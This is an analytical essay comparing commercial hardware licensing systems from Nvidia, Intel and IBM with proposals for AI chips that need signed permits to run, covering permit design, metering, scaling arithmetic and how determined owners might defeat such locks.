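Subscriptions bother customers for a different reason: the feature stops when they stop paying. Nvidia's first vGPU boards, the GRID K1 and K2, did not need a separate license. In 2015 Nvidia introduced one for their successors. Owners of the older boards lost nothing, but they had to accept a new recurring cost if they wanted newer hardware.

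Most vGPU customers stayed with Nvidia even though competitors offered GPUs that virtual machines could share without a license fee. AMD began selling such GPUs in 2016, and Intel advertised its 2022 Flex data-center GPUs the same way while it was preparing to charge for accelerators on its processors. Customers' design software had often been written and tested for Nvidia's cards, and programs that use CUDA need substantial changes to run on other GPUs. For these customers, switching could easily cost more than years of license fees. They might have paid for a system they disliked, so it is hard to tell how much they liked the license from the fact that they stayed.

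In May 2026 Nvidia dropped the license requirement for its simulation software, Omniverse. According to Nvidia's *License Server Overview (Legacy)*, customers can now use Omniverse for free in development and production, redistribute it, and run it without a license server. Free users get help from a forum and a Discord channel, but companies that want support from Nvidia's staff still need an AI Enterprise license.

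Nvidia gave no reason in its notice. Omniverse needs GPUs, so Nvidia may expect to earn more from extra hardware sales than it loses in fees. Free use also encourages developers to build on the software, the kind of adoption Intel's accelerators lacked. Nvidia made no such change for vGPU, which customers already depend on and pay for. A company can apparently run the same license system for both products and decide that the check is worth enforcing for only one.

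### IBM's mainframes

IBM has sold processing capacity by license for decades, and its customers have largely accepted it. IBM often ships mainframes, the large computers on which many banks and airlines process their transactions, with more processors than the customer has paid for. When the customer orders more capacity, IBM supplies an activation record and the machine's firmware turns on additional processors, normally while the machine keeps running.

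IBM customers can buy a permanent upgrade or pay by the day to turn on processors for a busy season. They can also keep a backup mainframe at a reduced price with most of its processors off, and turn them on if the main data center fails.

Mainframe customers often benefit from leaving some processors off. IBM and other companies base many software charges on the machine's capacity. If software costs $100,000 a year for each active processor, a customer that needs six out of ten saves $400,000 a year by leaving four off. Some inactive processors also serve as spares that take over when another fails. On Demand customers had neither benefit, because an inactive accelerator did not lower the software bill or protect the server from failure.

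Mainframe customers can also judge the value of an upgrade more easily. A bank whose mainframe is running at 95% capacity knows what another processor will do for it, and its existing software will use the new processor without changes. A Xeon customer could benefit from a database accelerator only with software that supported it.

IBM's customers did not welcome every restriction. The company also sells cheaper mainframe processors for particular kinds of work, such as running Linux. They are physically the same as the ordinary ones, but IBM's firmware and contracts limit what customers may run on them. In 2009 Neon Enterprise Software released zPrime, a program that moved ordinary work onto these processors to reduce customers' bills. Neon and IBM sued each other, and Neon withdrew zPrime in a 2011 settlement. Neon must have expected customers to bypass the limit if they could do so cheaply.

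In *Thoughts on software-defined silicon* on LWN, littoral (2022) claimed that IBM pioneered such charges in the 1970s and that they only work for a monopoly. IBM's customers do find it very hard to leave, since moving decades of software off a mainframe can take years. But HP and Sun, which competed with each other and with IBM, also sold large Unix servers with inactive processors that customers could turn on later. A vendor without a monopoly can evidently sell locked capacity, as long as customers see an advantage in it.

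### What buyers accept

The cases suggest that customers judge a license mostly by comparing it with the alternatives. The $50 Pentium upgrade looked bad next to a Core i3 for $15 more, and a locked Xeon looked bad next to an AMD processor with no fees. A vGPU license looks better next to the price of one GPU per user. Customers who cannot easily switch vendors will also pay for a license they would otherwise refuse, and both Nvidia and IBM have many such customers. These two influences are hard to separate with so few cases, because the vendors whose licenses saved customers money were also the ones whose customers had the most trouble switching.

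Telling buyers about the lock before they pay seems to help less than expected. IBM's customers know what they are getting because they negotiate over it, sometimes for months, but Intel also disclosed On Demand before the processors went on sale and listed which models had it. Disclosure may even have added to the anger. The owner of a Xeon 600 has little reason to think about three accelerators that nobody offers to turn on. A price list for the same circuits would constantly remind the owner that they work and that the owner is not allowed to use them. Byrne similarly attributed the frustration to the way On Demand upset buyers' understanding of what they were buying, rather than to disabled features, which Intel had shipped for years.

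Customers' understanding of what they are buying differs by product. Nvidia ties its license to software that it keeps updating, and customers who decline the license can still use the whole GPU in other ways. IBM's customers see themselves as buying a specific amount of capacity, which is set in the contract. Xeon customers thought they were buying a chip, and many of them regarded everything on it as theirs, even though the processor was complete without the locked features.

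IBM's system comes closest to a license for computing itself, because it covers general processing power above a set amount. But the customer chooses that amount and can pay to raise it. IBM wants to sell the extra capacity and has no reason to refuse. None of these customers had to accept a licensing system in which the issuer might refuse them a license.

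## Proposals to make AI chips require a permit to run

In January 2024, two reports proposed AI chips that stop or slow down without a current permit. RAND, a research organization in California, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Secure, Governable Chips*. Both addressed a weakness in export controls. The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but smuggled chips work as well as those sold to approved buyers. A follow-up CNAS paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

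The January reports covered several mechanisms and left much of the engineering open. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, April 2024) gave the first detailed design for offline licensing. Petrie kept the design as simple as possible so that chipmakers could introduce it soon.

### From request to expiry

In Petrie's design, each chip has a device ID that its owner can read but not change. The owner collects the IDs and sends them to a regulator by email or through a website. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. The chips themselves need no network connection.

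If the regulator approves, it creates a small file for each chip and signs it with its own key. The file contains the device ID, a license ID and an allowance. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, this permit would last 6.8 days.

The owner loads the file into the chip's memory. When the chip starts, or when its previous allowance runs out, it looks for a permit that meets four conditions:

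- The device ID in the permit is the chip's own.
- The license ID is higher than any the chip has already used.
- The allowance is reasonable, and not a negative number, for example.
- The signature is valid under the regulator's public key.

If the chip finds a permit, it records the license ID, adds the allowance to a meter and starts working normally. The meter falls by one with each clock cycle. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another permit. If it finds none, it sends an error message and stays halted until the owner supplies one.

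Under the license ID rule, an owner who uses permit 8 before permit 7 can never use permit 7. The chip also loses whatever remains on its meter when the power goes off. If that happens two days into a seven-day permit, the owner loses the other five days and needs a new permit.

If the smuggler's 2,400 chips had needed permits to run, they would have stopped working in China when their permits expired, unless the shell company kept applying for new permits in Malaysia and emailing the files to China. This would have been possible because a permit specifies a chip but not its location. To stop it, the regulator would have had to discover that the chips were missing, perhaps through a surprise inspection, and refuse the next request. CNAS therefore suggests combining permits with location verification, in which servers at known locations measure how quickly a chip responds to a signal and calculate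 its maximum distance from them.

### Why the chip needs secure firmware and memory

Petrie put the permit check in firmware so that a manufacturer could add it to chips it had already sold. Petrie estimated three months of work for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version, and deployment within a year in the best case. New hardware would take two to four years.

An owner who can install altered firmware can remove the permit check. The chip therefore needs secure boot, which verifies each time the chip starts that the manufacturer signed its firmware.

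Secure boot alone would still accept the manufacturer's older firmware, which has a valid signature and no permit check. The chip also needs rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only go up. If a released version has a flaw, the manufacturer has to fix it and get owners to install an update that raises the minimum. A chip without the update can run the flawed version indefinitely. Petrie suggests using attestation to check that each chip has raised its minimum.

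The third requirement is non-volatile memory that the owner cannot rewrite. If a chip recorded its latest license ID in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy that memory before using license 7, run the chip for a week, then restore the copy and use license 7 again. Signing the record would not help, because the old record would also have a valid signature.

Petrie's preferred solution is to record permits in tiny fuses that a chip can blow but not repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each permit uses one fuse, weekly permits for five years would use about 260. A chip with 50 spare fuses would need permits that each lasted more than five weeks to cover the same period, so a regulator's refusal to renew one would take longer to have an effect.

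A chip without suitable memory could instead create a request containing fresh random data each time it starts. The regulator would sign that request, and the signature would not work for any later request. The chip would not have to store a record of old permits, but its owner would need a new signature from the regulator after every restart.

Nvidia states in a product brief for one version of the H100 that a security component checks the GPU's firmware and protects against rollback. Petrie infers that the H100 has all the essential features, though it is unclear how much secure memory is free. The regulator's public key would be part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signing key would be as sensitive as the regulator's. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that accepted anyone's permits or required none.

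Petrie concedes that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack. An owner might tamper with the wiring so that the meter misses some clock cycles. Comparing several meters would make this harder, if a mismatch carried a penalty such as losing the remaining allowance. An owner might also disable the mechanism that halts the chip, and Petrie says only that the defense would depend on how the manufacturer built it. Petrie still thinks the design is worthwhile because such attacks might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

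### How later proposals changed the permit

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, following a workshop with hardware security researchers. They describe a permit as a temporary password for a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. When the permit runs out, the chip might shut down, run slowly or lose only one capability. A slower chip could still display messages and save its work, which would make an accidental expiry less damaging.

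The survey also explains that a chipmaker could not use the counters AI chips already have, because programmers use them to find out why software is slow and can reset them at will. A permit needs a meter that only the chip can change. To keep the meter's value through a power failure, the survey suggests saving it to flash memory about once an hour and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy for one last save. An owner could then keep the unused part of a permit after a restart, which Petrie's design does not allow.

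*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that a chip should regularly need a signed authorization from the compute provider and have to confirm to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with it. The chip would disable itself if its authorization expired or if someone tampered with it or moved it without permission. The owner would need separate authorization to connect more chips, or to switch a chip from running models to training them. Unlike Petrie's basic design, which only requires a file to reach the chip, this one also requires the chip to send back a trustworthy report. Hendrycks and colleagues present these features as an addition to export controls and do not expect them to be perfectly secure.

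Another group of proposals, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would let a chip enforce rules that its overseers could update. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. One rule would cap the total number of operations, and another would require an unexpired license only for computations above a given size. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency then commissioned a three-part study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines how to modify the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how countries could use a "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip to prove to each other what the chip has done and what it will do.

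Physical attack remained the main weakness of the firmware design. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025), Petrie proposed building the permit check into thousands of places on the chip. Each "security block" would control a small but necessary piece of circuitry, such as one that adds numbers or directs data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

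Each block works independently:

1. When the power comes on, its allowance is zero.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its piece of circuitry.

The random number replaces the record of used permits, so a block needs no secure non-volatile memory. It also needs no rewritable firmware, because the manufacturer builds the authorizer's public key into the circuit. Each block uses up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

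The drawback is much more traffic. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day. That comes to 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for every round, and the operator of an air-gapped data center might worry that someone could hide stolen data in them.

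Chipmakers could include this design only in future chips, and it takes years to design new chips and replace the old ones. Petrie does not report a prototype of either the firmware or the hardware version.

### What should a permit count?

The proposals differ on what a permit should limit. The table shows what a permit might specify to cover about a week of heavy use on an H100, and includes a limit on cluster size for comparison.

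| Unit | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 7 days | Needs a clock the owner cannot change |
| Clock cycles | 10^15 cycles | Idle chips use up permits too |
| Operations | 2.4 × 10^20 operations | Some operations are much larger than others |
| Memory transfers | 2 × 10^18 bytes | Depends heavily on the type of work |
| Size of cluster | At most 256 connected chips | Owners can divide a job among clusters |

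Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been running. Chips also tend to have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. But a permit for a set number of clock cycles does not determine how much work the chip does. A chip that uses 40% of its capacity could do two and a half times as much work with the same permit if its owner found a way to use its full capacity.

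A permit that counted operations would use the same unit as laws that define large AI models by the operations used to train them. But the regulator would have to decide what counts as one operation. An H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and developers can train models with a mix of both. O'Gara and colleagues, following RAND, list separate meters for floating-point and integer arithmetic. A permit that limited only one type would encourage owners to use the other.

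A limit on memory transfers would affect some uses far more than others. When a chip runs a language model for one user at a time, it reads each of the model's numbers from memory and does about two operations with it, or about one operation per byte if the numbers are 16-bit. Training processes many examples together, so it can do hundreds of operations per byte. A permit with enough memory transfers for a week of training might allow very few operations for a chatbot with one user, although most regulators would probably worry more about the training.

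A limit on cluster size, by contrast, never runs out. A chip could carry a list of approved partners, or count the devices on its high-speed network and slow down if there were too many. A cluster of 256 H100s would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of capacity, so its owner could not practically train a very large model. The same cluster could still run models for customers without needing more permits. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers are learning to train one model across several smaller clusters, which would weaken this limit much more than it would weaken permits for individual chips.

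### A training run of 10^26 operations

In 2023 President Biden ordered US developers to tell the government about AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in a law on advanced AI later that year. Suppose a company trains a model of this size on 10,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. The run takes

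10^26 / (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 289 days. If each permit lasts a week, each chip needs 42 of them, and the whole run needs 420,000.

Reviewing these permits one by one would take 7,000 hours at a minute each, so a regulator would more likely approve the company or the project and let software sign the files. The signing would be easy, since even Nvidia's smallest recommended license server can renew five licenses a second, or 10,000 in 33 minutes.

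The company would also need a very reliable way to load the files. Suppose each permit has a 99.99% chance of loading correctly. The chance that all 10,000 load correctly is

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so in almost two weeks out of three, at least one chip would have no valid permit. A job that needed every chip would pause until the company fixed the problem or switched to a spare. To avoid this, the company could load each permit a week early. But its chips would then always hold an extra week's allowance, and a regulator that wanted to stop the run might have to wait two weeks instead of one. Petrie recognizes the same conflict. The firmware design lets a chip store several permits to prevent interruptions, but an owner could stockpile them in case the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie's remedy is to require attestation that a chip has used its old permits before it gets new ones.

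The regulator can stop the run only when permits run out. If the company doesn't stockpile permits and the run isn't interrupted, the company renews its permits every seven days from day 7 to day 287. A regulator that learns on day 100 that the model is dangerous must wait until day 105 to refuse the renewal, when the run is 36% complete. CNAS says that offline licensing does not imply the ability to shut chips down remotely at will, and CNAS does not advocate such an ability.

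Spreading the renewals over the week would make a refusal begin to take effect almost immediately, because one chip in the cluster would need a new permit about every minute. The refusal would stop a seventh of the chips each day. Either way, the company would keep its saved copies of the partly trained model and could continue training on any chips that did not need permits.

Larger clusters leave the regulator fewer chances to intervene:

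| Chips | Length of run | Weekly rounds | Permits | Share of run completed in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 42 | 420,000 | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 | 500,000 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1 | 1,000,000 | All of it |

O'Gara and colleagues cite more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what leading developers use. With a million chips, the run would finish before the first permits expired. To get 42 rounds with 100,000 chips, the regulator would have to issue permits lasting only 16.8 hours. If each permit used one fuse, a chip would need about 2,600 fuses to last five years, far more than Petrie expects current chips to have available. Short permits would therefore require either new hardware or a design in which the chip must obtain new authorization each time.

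The regulator also could not tell from the permits that the company was training a model with 10^26 operations, because a company with 10,000 chips would need the same permits to train ten smaller models or run a chatbot. To enforce a limit on each model, the regulator would have to trust the company's application, inspect the data center, or require chips that could measure a whole job across the cluster. FlexHEG rules for computations above a given size would depend on such chips.

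### Which products the proposals cite

Several of these works cite commercial products as evidence that permits are feasible, but they draw different conclusions. O'Gara and colleagues make the most careful claim, citing Intel On Demand as a licensing system already in commercial use while noting that research on licenses for AI hardware is only beginning.

CNAS goes further in its December 2024 paper, saying that some firms offer "operating licenses" that allow "remote deactivation of certain chip features". It cites Intel On Demand and IBM's Capacity on Demand. Intel On Demand is a weak example because Intel published no command to revoke a license. IBM's system is a better example, since customers can pay for extra processors by the day.

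In its January 2024 report, CNAS describes a security module that would let a chip run only with a key periodically renewed by the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS says companies already use hardware licenses "of this kind" in some commercial contexts, but doesn't name a product in the report's summary. Unlike either Intel's or Nvidia's system, the module would combine the check inside the chip that Intel used with the periodic renewal that Nvidia uses.

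Petrie's 2024 paper relies on a different Nvidia product, some gaming GPUs whose cryptocurrency mining speed Nvidia limited in 2021. Petrie argues that offline licensing would probably be simpler to build than this limit, because the firmware would not have to tell one kind of work from another. The example also supports Petrie's warning about flawed releases, because soon after Nvidia introduced the limit, it accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit from one model.

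Hendrycks and colleagues compare periodic authorization to an owner's ability to remotely deactivate a lost or stolen iPhone. The iPhone feature shows that a company can operate a remote lock on a very large number of devices. But iPhone owners ask for the lock and benefit from it, so few have a reason to attack it, whereas a compute permit might stop a chip against its owner's wishes.

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher critical of the RAND and CNAS proposals, compared them to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and games, and also noted that Intel had already tried to enable hardware features remotely. Rohlf argued that a permit system would have to be nearly perfect to stay useful for long, because a government trying to evade export controls would spend much more on breaking it than anyone spends on unlocking a phone.

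Neither O'Gara and colleagues' discussion of licensing nor CNAS's December paper mentions Nvidia's vGPU licensing, which is surprising because it already applies to some uses of the H100. Intel's system provides evidence about checking a signature inside a chip, but a regulator planning to renew 10,000 permits a week would learn more from Nvidia's.

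## How far the shipped systems meet the needs of a compute permit

Intel and Nvidia have each built roughly half of what a compute permit needs. Intel On Demand checked licenses inside the chip, but those licenses had no documented expiry. Nvidia's vGPU leases expire after a day by default, but only a driver checks them. The table compares both systems with Petrie's 2024 firmware design for offline licensing.

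| | Intel On Demand | Nvidia vGPU licensing | Compute permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the license names | One processor | A virtual machine's network address | One chip |
| Place of the check | Processor | Driver | Chip firmware |
| Expiry | None documented | After one day by default | After a set number of clock cycles, about a week |
| Metering | Seconds, in the processor's memory | Lease times, on the license server | Clock cycles, in the chip |
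| Use without a network | Yes | Yes, with a license file | Yes |
| Speed of withdrawal | No documented method | A day to several years | Up to a week, or longer with stockpiled permits |
| What stops without a license | An accelerator | Nearly all of a vGPU's computing | The whole chip |
| Scale | 36 processor models at launch, sales unknown | About 32,000 machines per small server, total unknown | Millions of chips, none so far |

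### Where the designs differ

Intel On Demand comes closer to meeting a permit's need to identify a specific chip, because Nvidia issues its leases to virtual machines rather than chips. If the smuggler with 2,400 chips had depended on such leases, Nvidia could have cut off the customer's account but not those particular chips.

Nvidia's system comes closer to providing the expiry a compute permit needs, and Intel could not have matched it just by adding an expiry date to its licenses. Intel's Linux tool allows for 16 licenses per processor, and the processor's license count never falls. If the hardware has the same limit, weekly permits would reach it in less than four months. Each new license also needs a power cycle. In the 289-day training run described earlier, 41 renewals at five minutes each would take only about three and a half hours in total. But each one would stop the job and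 lose any computation since the last saved copy, so a chip that depends on permits has to accept new ones while it is working.

On Demand is the better evidence for metering, because its protected counter is fairly similar to Petrie's clock-cycle meter. A meter for operations would be harder to build, since it would have to collect counts from arithmetic units all over the chip. It is even harder to tell from Nvidia's records how much computing a customer does. According to Nvidia, one vGPU for Compute license covers either a single vGPU with all of a GPU's memory or up to 16 vGPU instances on one GPU.

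Both products can work without any connection to the vendor, who then has no quick way to withdraw a license. A compute permit has the same problem. In the 2025 design for embedded off-switches, Petrie explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. The chip therefore has to stop by itself when its permission runs out.

### What already works

Nearly every part of a permit system has already shipped in Intel On Demand or Nvidia vGPU. Intel's processors verified signed licenses issued for a specific chip, kept protected counters, and signed reports on the licenses and counters. Nvidia's license servers issue and renew leases, on air-gapped networks if necessary, and hospitals, universities and companies run them with ordinary IT staff. On Demand also had to be secure against the chip's own user, which is unusual. O'Gara and colleagues note that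 designers of chip security have mostly worked to protect users from outsiders.

The remaining gap looks small in theory. With new firmware, Intel could probably have used its existing counter to make licenses expire. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes RAND's version of offline licensing, which would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its permit expired. Nvidia's driver already limits the performance of an unlicensed vGPU on an H100 in a similar way.

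Proposals for compute permits rely on shipped systems as evidence. CNAS (2024) wrote that much of the required functionality was "already widely deployed", including on leading AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites On Demand as a precedent for limiting how much a chip may compute. It adds that manufacturers would have to build the feature into future chips, and that a law or treaty would probably have to require this.

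Issuing permits would be easy even for a whole year's output of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023. Weekly permits for all of them would come to

4,000,000 / 604,800 ≈ 6.6 per second

Two of Nvidia's smallest recommended license servers, each handling five renewals per second, could keep up if the requests were spread evenly over the week. Petrie's embedded off-switches would need 23,000 licenses per second for a million chips, which would take about 4,600 such servers. A government or a large company could easily afford that many.

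These facts are good evidence that a permit system would not be too complicated to run, but much weaker evidence that owners would not break it.

### Why paying customers are a weak test

Suppose a customer would gain G by using a chip without a license. Let C be the cost of defeating the lock, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss if that happens. Cheating pays only if

G > C + pL

A company that shares 100 H100s among virtual machines could save at most $450,000 a year by not paying for licenses, at the 2024 list price of $4,500 per GPU. If Nvidia found out, the company could lose its support and updates and face a lawsuit. If we assume, for illustration, a loss of $5 million and a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected loss pL is $1 million, so the company should pay even if defeating the lock costs nothing.

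Nvidia's contract-only licenses show that this can happen, because C is zero for them and Nvidia sells them anyway.

At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, the 2,400 smuggled chips are worth $72 million if they work and very little if they don't. The smuggler is already breaking the law and has no support contract to lose, so pL adds almost nothing. The lock itself has to deter the smuggler, which means C must exceed $72 million, or $30,000 per chip.

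When business customers pay for a license, this shows only that the cost of breaking the lock (C) plus the expected legal penalty (pL) was high enough to deter them from breaking it. They might pay because the lock is excellent, or because a poor lock is backed by good lawyers. The commercial record therefore provides very little evidence about C, the only part that matters against a smuggler.

A state may value the chips at far more than their price because they could give it military or economic power. A faction that seized power could take over a data center along with its engineers, and would not fear a lawsuit from Nvidia. Either could hold the chips for years and destroy some of them while learning to unlock the rest. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in use for about three years, and suggest that replacing them regularly would limit the damage from a successful attack.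 This works only if the attacker wants the newer chips and can't keep using the old ones.

Diversion is a real risk. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

### Contract, driver and chip against a determined owner

Much of the cost of breaking a lock comes before the first success. If an attacker spends F on finding a method and then v on applying it to each of n chips, then

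cost per chip = F/n + v

With thousands of chips, F hardly matters unless it is enormous. The place of the check largely determines v.

A contract has no technical barrier, so F and v are both zero. With a driver check, F is the cost of understanding the software, but v is still almost zero because the owner can copy the altered driver. The GPU never checks the license, so altering the driver is enough to remove the restriction.

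A check in signed firmware is harder to defeat, but the added cost per chip, v, depends on the kind of attack. A method that exploits a firmware flaw can be as cheap to copy as an altered driver, and a smuggler has no reason to install the update that fixes the flaw. With a physical attack, the attacker may have to repeat the work on every chip. For example, if the fixed cost F is $20 million and is spread over n = 10,000 chips, an attack that needs no further work costs $2,000 per chip. If each chip also needs $20,000 of laboratory work, the total is $22,000 per chip.

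Even that may not be enough against the main threat Petrie considers, a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. After buying 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, the project would have $70,000 per chip left for unlocking them. A good lock therefore has to make unlocking unreliable as well as expensive.

This is the point of Petrie's thousands of security blocks. Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damaging the circuit around it 99% of the time, and has to disable 1,000 blocks. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success on one chip is

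0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. The attempts are not independent if all the blocks have the same design flaw, so Petrie suggests putting several different designs in each chip.

Ansari doubts that the blocks could be as small as Petrie proposes, arguing that 40,000 transistors leaves little room for circuits that detect disturbances in the power supply or hide what the block is doing. Part of this concern seems overstated, because a block in Petrie's main design stores only a public key, so an attacker who measured its power use would find no secret to steal. An attacker could still try to disturb the signature check, and protecting against that takes up space.

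Proposals also differ on whether the check should run on the AI chip itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favors the small processors already on AI chips, which have direct access to the chip's state and are hard to tamper with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on separate devices, which engineers can design for security alone and add to existing chips. It notes, however, that these devices have to infer from the outside what the chip is doing. They would be better suited to detecting violations than to stopping a chip that nobody can inspect.

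### The record of the locks

In 2021, enthusiasts bypassed the software restriction that reserved vGPU for Nvidia's professional cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack*.

On Demand's record is less clear. When the program's end became public in 2026, Killian was still hoping somebody would find a way to unlock the processors, which suggests no method was circulating. But this is only weak evidence of a strong lock, because few people had a reason to attack it. An attacker would have needed an expensive server and would have gained an accelerator that little software used.

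The number of attempts makes a big difference to how much silence can prove. Suppose the lock was weak enough that any serious team had a 10% chance of breaking it. If 100 teams had tried, the chance that all of them failed would be

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

so their failure would be strong evidence of a better lock. If only two had tried, the chance would be 81%. Nobody knows how many tried, and a team that succeeded might have kept quiet.

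Outside researchers also miss flaws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that Intel reported 21 hardware vulnerabilities for 2024 and said it had found all of them internally.

Other Intel security features have had weaknesses. The same report describes how a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, despite the module's high security certification. Researchers have also found many vulnerabilities in SGX, the memory protection that Intel sold through On Demand. These failures show that a well-funded chipmaker can ship a security feature that one or two people can break, but they don't show that the license check was weak, because it did a different job.

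In the early and mid-2010s, iPhone owners could often get around Apple's restrictions on software, but by 2024 publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone years without an update. Apple strengthened its restrictions while a great many people were trying to break them, and On Demand never had that kind of testing.

### Whether current AI chips are ready

In 2024 Petrie concluded from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 appeared to have the security features a firmware permit needs. Later analysts mostly accept that such features exist, but doubt they would withstand an attack by the chip's owner.

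Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features for cloud companies whose customers share hardware. The company with physical access to the chip usually doesn't want to break it in that setting, but may be the attacker under a permit system.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges that the relevant features of current and next-generation AI chips "appear unlikely to be robust". It found that chipmakers rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that Nvidia did not pay researchers for reporting flaws. It also says that leading AI chips lack a separate module used only for security, and that companies have an incentive to choose speed over protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, however, says that the security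 logic on some AI chips' internal processors appears to have formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that it follows its specification. Such a proof can rule out many logical flaws, but normally assumes that nobody is tampering with the circuit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the same firmware approach as Petrie. It says licenses on current chips may be possible but are "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". It suggests adding security cameras or other ways to detect tampering, which would require access to the building.

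In a 2026 review, Ansari classifies hardware-enforced permits as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari is more optimistic about stopping businesses that want to avoid fees or reporting, since they usually attack software and existing techniques can in principle stop most of their attacks. States could alter individual chips in a laboratory, but Ansari thinks they could not do this to thousands. Ansari considers a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing a more serious threat. For states, Ansari proposes the standard that tampering should leave evidence for an inspector to find. That could work for a country that has signed a treaty and admits inspectors, but it is of little use for smuggled chips in an unknown building.

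Nvidia has said little in public about what its chips could support. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored a bill on tracking AI chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could implement the bill's measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This dispute is about location reporting, which doesn't require a circuit that stops the chip from computing.

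### Requirements that nobody has tested

No vendor has publicly demonstrated a permit check inside an AI chip that controls the chip's core function. Every path a useful computation could take would need a lock, or the owner might rewrite programs to use the unlocked paths. Petrie proposes an audit of the chip's layout to find such gaps. The locks must also not slow the chip down, so Petrie would place them where signals have time to spare, but acknowledges that they could complicate the layout. A faulty lock on the core could disable a $30,000 chip, whereas one on Intel's QuickAssist would disable compression.

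No one has tried permits on thousands of chips working on a single job. Nvidia's license servers can handle that many machines, but when one virtual desktop loses its license, the others carry on. In a training run, one stopped chip can hold up all the rest. O'Gara and colleagues list verification across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question, and warn about false alarms from devices that detect tampering. If such devices wrongly stopped each chip once in ten years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have 1,000 false stops a year, or nearly three a day, and a cluster of 100,000 would have more than one an hour. Companies that train large models already use spare chips and frequent saved copies to cope with failures, but nobody has measured how many failures a permit system would add.

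Adding a lock to chips that customers already own would also be new. Intel built On Demand into its processors before selling them, and Nvidia introduced its vGPU license only for new boards. For a firmware permit, Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install the update. If that isn't possible, governments could make the update a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would work well on a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but not on a smuggler, who has no warranty and does not ask for export approval.

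Waiting for new chips with built-in locks would avoid this problem only gradually. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Petrie cites Emberson and Owen's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, every new chip had a lock and no old chip wore out, the share of computing power without locks after t months would be

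2^(−t/10)

or half after ten months and about 4% after four years. But the old chips would still be just as powerful as before, and 100,000 unlocked H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

The first locked chips might have a flaw too. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but they usually cannot repair a circuit after making the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

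## Who would hold the power to grant and refuse permits

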